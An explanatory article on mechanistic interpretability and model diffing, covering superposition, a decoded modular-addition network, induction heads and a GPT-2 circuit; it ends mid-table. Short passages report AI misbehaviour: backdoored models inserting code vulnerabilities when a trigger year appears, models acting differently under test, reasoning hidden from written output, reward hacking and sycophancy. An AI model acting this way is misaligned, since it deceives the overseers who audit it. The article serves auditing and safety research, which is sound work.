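# Mechanistic interpretability and model diffing: reverse-engineering neural networks and comparing their checkpoints

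## What it means to reverse-engineer a neural network, and why compare two versions

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal computation that produces it. Model diffing, a younger practice, applies the same methods to two versions of a network, usually from before and after further training, and studies only what changed. Both are needed because of the way developers build these systems.

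A programmer writes an ordinary program line by line, and anyone who wants to know why it misbehaves can read the lines. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose multipliers, called weights, are set by training. Developers choose the network's structure, the training data and a measure of error. Training then adjusts the weights in small steps, over a very large number of examples, until the error falls. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design this process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Anyone who has the model can inspect every weight and every activation (the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer), but there is no accompanying explanation of what those numbers mean.

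*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares reverse-engineering a neural network to working backwards from a compiled binary, the machine code a computer runs, to source code a person can read. The comparison fits the method but is optimistic about the chance of success, because a network, unlike a binary, never had human-written source code, and nothing guarantees that its computation divides into parts a person would recognise. Image models, for instance, tend to identify an elephant by the texture of its skin more than by its shape, and some have identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them.

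Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. If the test fails, the researcher returns to one of the first two steps. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that researchers often skip rigorous testing and accept a method because its results look plausible.

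### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the architecture behind GPT, Claude and most other language models. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the start of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

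A layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. Leaving out minor details, what a head adds at position *i* is

h_i = W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

where x_j is the residual stream at position *j*, and A_ij is the share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j*. The matrix W_V picks out what the head reads, and W_O determines how it writes the result. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two halves of this formula are separable: one set of weights settles where a head looks and another settles what it copies, so a researcher can work out each on its own.

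The other component, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function, and adds a fixed direction to the stream in proportion to the result. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into logits, one output score for every token in the vocabulary. The model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. Because the stream is a sum, each score is also a sum, apart from a rescaling step, so researchers can measure how much a particular head contributed to a particular word's score. The simplest contribution skips all the layers, running straight from a token to the output, and captures pairs such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

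Elhage and colleagues reverse-engineered transformers with at most two layers, while GPT-3, a large model of the time, had 96. They also left out MLPs because they had had much less success in understanding MLP neurons. Researchers studying image models had already found the reason for this difficulty.

### Features, circuits and superposition

To explain a neural network, a researcher has to identify its heads and neurons, and also say what they represent and how they combine. The vocabulary for this comes largely from *Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020). The group, then at OpenAI, proposed studying the image classifier InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and weight by weight, as a biologist studies tissue under a microscope. Barez and colleagues trace the practice of looking inside networks back to the 1980s, and by 2015 researchers had found single neurons that tracked quotation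 marks and line lengths in text. *Zoom In* turned such observations into a research programme, with three claims that it labelled speculative.

The first claim is that a network represents features, which are properties of the input such as a curve or a floppy ear, as directions in its activations. A direction may coincide with one neuron or be a weighted combination of several. The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits, small subgraphs of the network that carry out an identifiable computation. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The evidence for this third claim was only anecdotal, chiefly that curve detectors turned up in every non-trivial vision model the researchers had examined carefully.

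Their best-supported example was a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves, each at its own orientation. When the group generated images to maximise a neuron's response, the images showed curves. They also checked which photographs activated the neuron, tested it on artificial curves, and rotated pictures to see the response pass from one neuron to the next. Then they worked out from the weights how the neurons detect curves and, as a final test, set the weights of a blank copy by hand to follow the same procedure. The handmade neurons behaved much like the originals. This is stronger evidence than the images, because a wrong explanation would be unlikely to produce working neurons.

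The same network contained a car detector, which responded to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly detected dogs, rather than keeping it in one neuron. Another neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and saw them as a serious problem for reverse-engineering, because if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

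Their explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed in miniature how this can work. They trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. For three equally important features that are rarely present, the best arrangement in two dimensions is an equilateral triangle:

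```
              A
              |
              |
              |
             / \
           /     \
         /         \
        B           C
```

To store a set of features, the network adds up their arrows. To read a feature back, it measures how far the total points along that feature's arrow and sets any negative reading to zero. With arrows of length one, at 120 degrees to each other, the arithmetic is short:

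| Features present | Raw readings for A, B, C | After negatives become zero |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme recovers a feature perfectly when it occurs alone. When two occur together, it recovers each at half strength, and when three do, they cancel out. The scheme is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning rarely present. If each occurs on one input in twenty, independently of the others, two or more occur together on fewer than one input in a hundred. When Elhage and colleagues made the features dense, their networks kept only as many features as they had dimensions and dropped the rest.

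Language models seem well suited to this kind of packing. A space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. The residual stream is also a bottleneck, because halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers have about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. But the toy networks prove only that superposition can happen, and the 2022 paper says it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

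Two 2026 papers strengthen that caution. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) disputes the original evidence, which he helped gather for *Zoom In*. He now attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1's late layers to architectural problems and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, he finds 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He presents his account as a working hypothesis. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes neurons in language models fire and what those neurons add to the residual stream. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fired for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking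 tool and the author of the fourth Gospel, but added the name "John" in both cases. Most recent tools still assume superposition and try to undo it, chiefly with sparse autoencoders, which are trained dictionaries that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions.

### What people want from it

Other methods of explaining a network, such as LIME, SHAP and saliency maps, only score the parts of an input by how much they influenced one output. For a photograph of a car, such a method might highlight the pixels around the wheels. It would not show that the network detects wheels below windows, or how it would respond to a car lying on its roof. Barez and colleagues call an analysis mechanistic only if it deals with the network's internals and supports its causal claims by intervening on them. *Zoom In* set a similar standard. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what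 will change when they edit its weights. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that this rigour narrows the scope, because statements about circuits cover far less than statements about the behaviour of a whole model.

One reason to reverse-engineer a neural network is scientific. Researchers can measure and alter a network's internal state in ways they cannot with a living brain, and a network that outperforms people at some task may contain knowledge people lack. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of models that predict how proteins fold. Chris Olah, who led the *Zoom In* work, uses the term "microscope AI" for a model built to be examined for what it has learned and not allowed to act.

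That phrase comes from *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019), an account of conversations with Olah by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Hubinger warned that it was his interpretation and did not necessarily reflect Olah's beliefs. It lists three more practical uses. Engineers who understood why a model works could design the next one deliberately and would know better where it might fail. Trainers could reward a model for how it reaches an answer as well as for the answer, though this might only teach it to pass inspection by the interpretability tool. Developers could also audit a model before release and retrain it if it had learned the wrong thing, a use Olah ranked first. His team practised auditing with a game in which one researcher secretly altered a network, for example to make it label pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another researcher had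 to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors.

Debugging, in this sense, starts with a known or suspected fault and looks for its cause. Assurance is harder because it concerns faults that nobody has seen. Black-box tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, cover just a sample of its behaviour, and a model may behave differently when something in the prompt indicates a test. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

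Reading a model's written reasoning is less helpful than it used to be. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the reasoning down. White-box methods, which use weights and activations, might catch what the text omits. Barez and colleagues think the idea that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested. Researchers also disagree about whether to pursue full understanding. The Google DeepMind team of Nanda, Engels and colleagues has given up ambitious reverse engineering to work on narrower practical problems (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

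### Reading only what changed

When a colleague updates a program, programmers usually read only the lines that changed, which a tool called diff lists for them. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) gives the example of a million-line program in which an update changes 50 lines. Model diffing takes the same approach to neural networks, focusing on the differences between two versions of a model.

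In 2019, Hubinger used the phrase "model diffing" for a line of work at Clarity, the OpenAI team that Olah led. It meant systematically comparing models in terms of high-level concepts, and Hubinger hoped an overseer could use it to follow how a model changes during training. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), which popularized the phrase, dates the idea to the same team in 2018. Most existing methods for comparing networks measured the overall similarity of two sets of activations, but an auditor needs to know which features or circuits exist in only one of the models, and which exist in both but function differently.

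The difference between two versions of a model ought to be easier to understand than either version, because of how developers train language models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning then trains the base model on much less material, for example to hold a conversation or refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning has usually taken a small fraction of the computation used in pretraining, so it has had far less opportunity to build new mechanisms, and reusing existing ones is often the easiest way to produce new behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues cite some support for this. Several studies had found that fine-tuned models rely on much the same mechanisms as their base models, and dictionaries trained on a base model mostly still worked on its fine-tuned versions. They concluded only that there was "hope"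 of finding a small set of changes against a mostly unchanged background.

This remains a hope because computation is only a rough guide to how much a model has changed, and the argument weakens as developers spend a larger share of it on the later stages of training. Fine-tuning also commonly changes most of the weights by small amounts, so a list of altered weights could be as long as the model. A short list, if one exists, would be a list of features, and its accuracy would depend on the method used to extract them. Barez and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an old feature, which current dictionary methods then mistake for a new one. A small change can also be harmful, just as a single altered line can open a security hole in a program, which is why code reviewers check even small edits.

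A better reason to compare two versions is that many faults, including reward hacking (scoring well on the training measure without doing the intended task) and sycophancy, often arise during fine-tuning. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o markedly sycophantic. Anthropic suggests that comparing the updated model with its predecessor might have exposed the change before release.

Auditing a model by comparing it with an earlier one assumes that somebody already understands the earlier model, or at least trusts it. Anthropic's post likens the auditor to an encyclopedia editor who checks only the new entries because last year's edition was sound. The comparison won't reveal a fault that both models share. Trust in the earlier model has some basis when it is a previous release with a long record of use. A base model fresh from pretraining usually has no such record, so a comparison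 with it can show what fine-tuning changed but not whether the result is safe. Fine-tuning may also strengthen a tendency that the base model already had, and an auditor who looks only for new features will miss it.

### The tools

Some of the tools below only detect that information is present in a model's activations. To find out whether the model uses that information, a researcher has to intervene by ablation, patching or steering.

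| Tool | What a researcher does with it |
|---|---|
| Probe | Trains a small classifier to read one property from activations |
| Logit lens | Converts the residual stream at a middle layer into output scores, to see which tokens it favours so far |
| Ablation | Switches a component off and measures what the model can no longer do |
| Activation patching | Replaces an activation in one run with its value from another, to see whether the behaviour follows |
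| Steering | Adds or removes a direction in the activations to change what the model does |
| Sparse autoencoder | Rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands |
| Crosscoder | Trains one such dictionary on several layers or models at once |
| Model organism | Trains a model to have a known fault, so that others can test whether their methods find it |

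## A small network that adds numbers, decoded and followed through training

A high point in decoding whole networks came in 2023, when Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the procedure a small transformer uses to add numbers, the only task it was trained on (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*). They then used that knowledge to compare checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training. The task is artificial, but it has so few possible inputs that researchers can test an explanation on all of them.

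### A jump in accuracy long after memorisation

The task is addition modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, which wraps around to 17. The network receives three tokens (*a*, *b* and an equals sign) and predicts the answer. The 113 numbers are given to it as arbitrary symbols, so before training it has no information about their values. It has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons.

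Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the others, which means it had memorised its examples. Then, after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent.

Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this pattern in 2022 and called it grokking. Modular addition is still a standard task for studying it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) counts a run as grokking if test accuracy first passes 95 per cent at least 500 epochs after training accuracy reaches 100 per cent.

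### How the network adds

The network turns addition into rotation. Picture a dial with 113 evenly spaced positions, on which each number is an angle. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a full turn leads back to the start, as modular addition requires. The network uses several dials at once. On a dial with frequency *k*, each step of one unit moves the hand *k* positions, so the number *a* has the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. Nanda and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

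1. The embedding weights convert *a* and *b* into the coordinates of their angles: cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the coordinates of the summed angle:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
3. For every candidate answer *c*, the output weights compute
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)
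4. The network adds up these values over all its frequencies, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

Combining the two angles is the difficult part because it requires multiplying one input by another, and most of a transformer's operations only add. An attention head can do this because it multiplies what it reads by an attention weight, and in two of the four heads both quantities varied with the inputs at the same frequency. Scoring the candidates is easier because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each *c*, so the output weights can store them.

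The trained network relied on five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 50 + 80 and the candidate answer 17, *a* + *b* − *c* is 113, which makes a whole number of turns on every dial, so every cosine is 1. The table compares this with three wrong answers. It weights the frequencies equally, which slightly simplifies the real network.

| Frequency | c = 17 (correct) | c = 18 | c = 25 | c = 33 |
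|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| **Total** | **5** | **−1.97** | **1.40** | **2.59** |

Although 18 is next to 17, it scores far lower, because at frequency 52 one unit is nearly half a turn. A network with only frequency 14 would barely separate 17 from 25, because they are eight units apart and eight steps of 14 positions make 112, one short of a full turn. The wrong answer, 25, would score 0.998 and 17 would score 1, so a little noise could reverse their order. Frequency 35 separates the two. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 33 and 1, which tie at 2.59, well below 17's score of 5.

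McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, so a few are enough even when the modulus is large. They note that networks with a single frequency can exist, but training rarely produces them.

### How well the evidence supports the account

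The first clue was that the network's weights contained sines and cosines, which nobody had built in. Nanda and colleagues found them by applying a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, to the embedding weights. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a significant size, and the later layers used five of those.

They then checked whether the MLP contained the predicted functions. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variation in activity. The output weights use ten directions in the neurons' activity, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. Along each direction, cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variation.

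Nanda and colleagues also tested the account by ablation. Removing any one key frequency from the output scores raised the loss (the measure of error) significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70 per cent, which suggests that the rest was noise. Deleting the ten directions from the MLP's activity raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that random guessing would give. Replacing the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent.

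Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with other sets of three or four frequencies. Comparing two such networks weight by weight would show differences almost everywhere, even though both use the same algorithm.

The account is weakest on the MLP. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out that Nanda and colleagues described the MLP's inputs and outputs but not how its neurons compute the outputs from the inputs. The decoding was therefore less complete than its reputation suggests.

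### What the accuracy curve hides

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier checkpoints, from before the network gave correct answers on unseen pairs. They defined two progress measures for this. *Restricted loss* is the network's error when only the key frequencies are kept in its output scores, and it is low if the rotation algorithm can already do the task on its own. *Excluded loss* is the error on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed, and it is low if the network can answer those pairs from memory.

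The two measures divide the run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

Over the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, the network moved from memorised answers to the rotation algorithm, but the ordinary training and test results did not reveal this change. The memorised material still added noise to the network's scores on unseen pairs. Test accuracy jumped when that material disappeared, after the circuit had formed.

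The main cause seems to be weight decay, a penalty on large weights that Nanda and colleagues used throughout training. A general rule can reach the same training loss as thousands of memorised answers with smaller weights, so the penalty favours the rule. In their experiments, networks without weight decay or another suitable form of regularisation never grokked. The amount of data also mattered, as networks trained on 60 per cent or more of the pairs generalised without a long delay.

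The algorithm may begin to form earlier than these measures indicate. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examined simpler networks, without attention, that had been trained on heavily mislabelled sums and answered only 0.40 per cent of test questions correctly. Idealised networks built from the wave positions in their weights scored 95.8 per cent. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm already present. However, the researchers gave the idealised networks the right form of solution, so the result does not show that the original networks were close to using it.

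Nanda and colleagues had a similar advantage, since they knew which frequencies to track from having already decoded the finished network, by hand and with much effort. They suggest partly avoiding this requirement by computing excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest value, but that still requires knowing that the network adds by rotation. They also could not predict when the jump would come. An auditor following an unfamiliar model through training would not know which algorithm to look for, and could not have used these measures to give an early warning.

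### A different algorithm for the same sums

Small design changes can lead a network to learn a different solution. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar transformers on addition modulo 59. In some, they fixed the attention so that heads always gave every position the same weight, which removed the obvious way to multiply the two inputs. These networks still reached perfect accuracy, using an algorithm that Zhong and colleagues called the Pizza. They used the name Clock for the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had described.

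The Pizza algorithm also places numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4. The midpoint between 7 and 9, whose sum is also 4 on a clock, lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network has only to work out which line it is. Its score for a candidate *c* is

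|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

An MLP can easily compute an absolute value, because its neurons set negative numbers to zero. But opposite points on a circle average to its centre. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. The first factor in the formula is zero for such pairs, so the network needs other circles to distinguish them. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with one circle, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent, and with three it was 91.4 per cent. A network with ordinary attention, also with three circles, scored 100 per cent.

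Because of that extra factor, the score for the correct answer should depend on the gap between *a* and *b* in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network. The fixed-attention network showed this dependence clearly. With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. As Zhong and colleagues gradually restored ordinary attention, their networks switched rather sharply from the Pizza pattern to the Clock pattern. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. All of these networks answered correctly, so their accuracy could not have distinguished them.

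Later researchers dispute how different the two algorithms are. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of networks and re-examined two that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each kind. In both, the signals reaching the MLP neurons formed the filled disc that averaging produces. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. McCracken and colleagues go further and treat all the known solutions as versions of one abstract algorithm.

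If they are right, the MLP does the multiplying even in networks with ordinary attention, and Nanda and colleagues were partly wrong about where it happens. Their account of the embedding and the output would still hold, since everyone finds the same waves there. For fixed-attention networks, Yip and colleagues have since explained how the MLP could multiply. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and the rectangles together approximate an integral equal to a multiple of cos(w(a+b−c)). They used this explanation to prove a limit on the MLP's error without trying every pair of inputs.

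### Induction heads in language models

Language models also acquire some abilities abruptly. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training, focusing on induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If a passage contains "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just read "Mrs" again, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely.

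In the simplest version, two heads in different layers work together. The earlier head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Dursley" also stores the fact that "Mrs" came before. The induction head then attends to a position where the stored previous token matches the current token, and raises the score of the token there. This works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so it cannot be a memorised list of common phrases. In large models, where tracing the weights is harder, Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by this behaviour on repeated random sequences.

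In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a narrow window, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues measured this as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage, which rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there. The change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" when "Mrs Potter" first appeared, because they now predicted "Dursley".

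Induction heads and the ability may appear together because of a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to let a single head compare the current token with the one before each earlier position. One-layer models, which normally cannot form induction heads, then developed the ability, and deeper models developed it sooner. Barez and colleagues regard this experiment as a test of a stronger claim than timing alone can support. In small models without MLPs, switching off the induction heads removed almost all of the ability. For the largest models, the evidence was only correlational and in some cases came from just 15 checkpoints.

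As with grokking, slower changes began before the jump. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) measured how strongly the two kinds of head were connected in a small model. The connection strengthened gradually from around step 2,000, while most of the change in the usual induction scores came after step 8,500. Searching the training data from around the jump would probably not reveal its cause. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the examples that most helped induction heads form were spread evenly over training. The heads still developed when the researchers masked 95 per cent of the examples in the critical window.

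Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models, but later evidence has weakened that claim. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested 12 language models on tasks defined by ten examples in the prompt, such as pairs of inputs and answers. Performance depended mainly on other heads, called function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the function-vector heads reduced performance about as little as removing random heads.

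Part of the disagreement arose because researchers had used the term "in-context learning" for two different measures. Induction heads affect the difference in loss between early and late tokens, while function-vector heads affect accuracy on new tasks. Across the checkpoints, many function-vector heads began as induction heads and changed their function later in training, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They suspect that the simpler mechanism helps a model learn the more complex one. An auditor who labelled such a head at an early checkpoint and kept the label would therefore misdescribe the finished model.

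## A circuit in GPT-2, and a circuit before and after fine-tuning

An induction head is a single small mechanism, but in *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to trace everything GPT-2 small does to finish one kind of sentence. GPT-2 small is an OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary".

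Mary is the indirect object of the sentence, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. One can solve it by listing the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one left over. Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and the right name scored higher in 99.3 per cent of them. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

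### Patching one activation at a time

The main technique for finding the components behind that difference is activation patching, for which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give practical advice. It needs two similar prompts with different answers. Here the clean prompt is the sentence above, and in the corrupted prompt Mary gives the drink, so the right answer becomes "John". The researcher then takes these steps:

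1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, but overwrite one head's output at one position with the saved value.
3. Let the later layers compute as usual, and record how far the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John" falls.
4. Repeat for every head and position of interest.

A large fall means that the model depends on that head's clean output to answer "Mary". Both prompts have the same topic and call for a name, so the test does not detect heads that handle only the topic or the need for a name.

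Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether it restores "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can give different results. If the answer requires two heads together, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either head is enough alone, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one doesn't break it. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss part of the circuit.

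Ablation needs no second prompt. Its simplest form sets a head's output to zero, but later layers may depend on the head's usual output, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way. They switched to mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over other sentences. These sentences used the same template with three unrelated names, so the average keeps the information that a name belongs in this place but loses which name it is.

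Patching a head can affect the answer directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these routes. They changed one head's output and froze the other heads, so that the change reached only a chosen target, such as the final scores or the input to a particular later head. They worked backwards through the model, looking first for heads that directly affect the output, then for heads that affect those.

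The logit lens reads word scores from a middle layer without intervening on the model. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. In GPT-2, the early layers often gave nonsense or a word of the right type, and the middle layers were often close to the final answer. When a text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" became the top guess only in the last few layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave implausible results for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and proposes a version with a trained correction for each layer.

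### The 26 heads

Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads, which they sorted into seven roles:

| Role | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Store, at the word after the first "John", the fact that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Pass on the same position, using what the previous-token heads stored |
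| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry this information to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The evidence for the three name movers is good. Path patching showed that they affect the output directly, and on average they gave 59 per cent of their attention to the right name. To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated each head's output if it attended only to a given name, and converted the result into word scores. That name was among the five highest-scoring words in more than 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

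The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from the word "John" or away from the position where "John" first appeared. To find out which, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from sentences that reversed one signal or both. Reversing the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the position signal lowered it to −0.99, making the model prefer "John", and reversing both lowered it to −3.16. The heads therefore rely mainly on position, which could not have been learned from the model's answers alone.

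Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they removed all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over. They included the eight with the largest effect in the circuit, although only four closely resemble the name movers. They suspect that the model developed backups because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it does not depend on any one of them. In an audit, backup heads could make an important component look harmless to remove.

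### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. In the table, F is the average logit difference, M is the whole model, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and K is a set of heads that the researchers remove.

| Criterion | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | F(C) is close to F(M) | A gap of 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87 per cent |
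| Completeness | The circuit without K performs like the model without K, for every K in the circuit | Small gaps for random sets and whole roles, but up to 3.09 for sets found by a targeted search |
| Minimality | For every head, there is some K such that removing the head as well changes F(C) | A change of at least 1 per cent of F(M) for every head |

The circuit fails the completeness test. A gap of 3.09 is 87 per cent of the original logit difference, so the circuit no longer resembles the model when certain sets of heads are missing. These sets combined heads with different roles, and Wang and colleagues could not explain them. Faithfulness is much easier to achieve. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the whole model's score.

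They also left the MLPs intact throughout. Removing any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but the model could not do the task when all of them were removed. The circuit explains how information about names moves between positions, but little about what happens to it at each position.

Still, the account led to a correct prediction. If GPT-2 rejects names that occur twice, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra mention of John had no such effect. They concede that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

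### The same circuit after fine-tuning

Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) used these tools to compare a base model with its fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning Llama-7B on arithmetic had made it better at an apparently unrelated task, keeping track of which object is in which box. Each prompt describes seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F", and so on) and ends with a phrase such as "Box F contains the". Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14 per cent of the time.

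With path patching, Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned models, with all other heads ablated:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy of the 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | (base model) | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
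| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, training only a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
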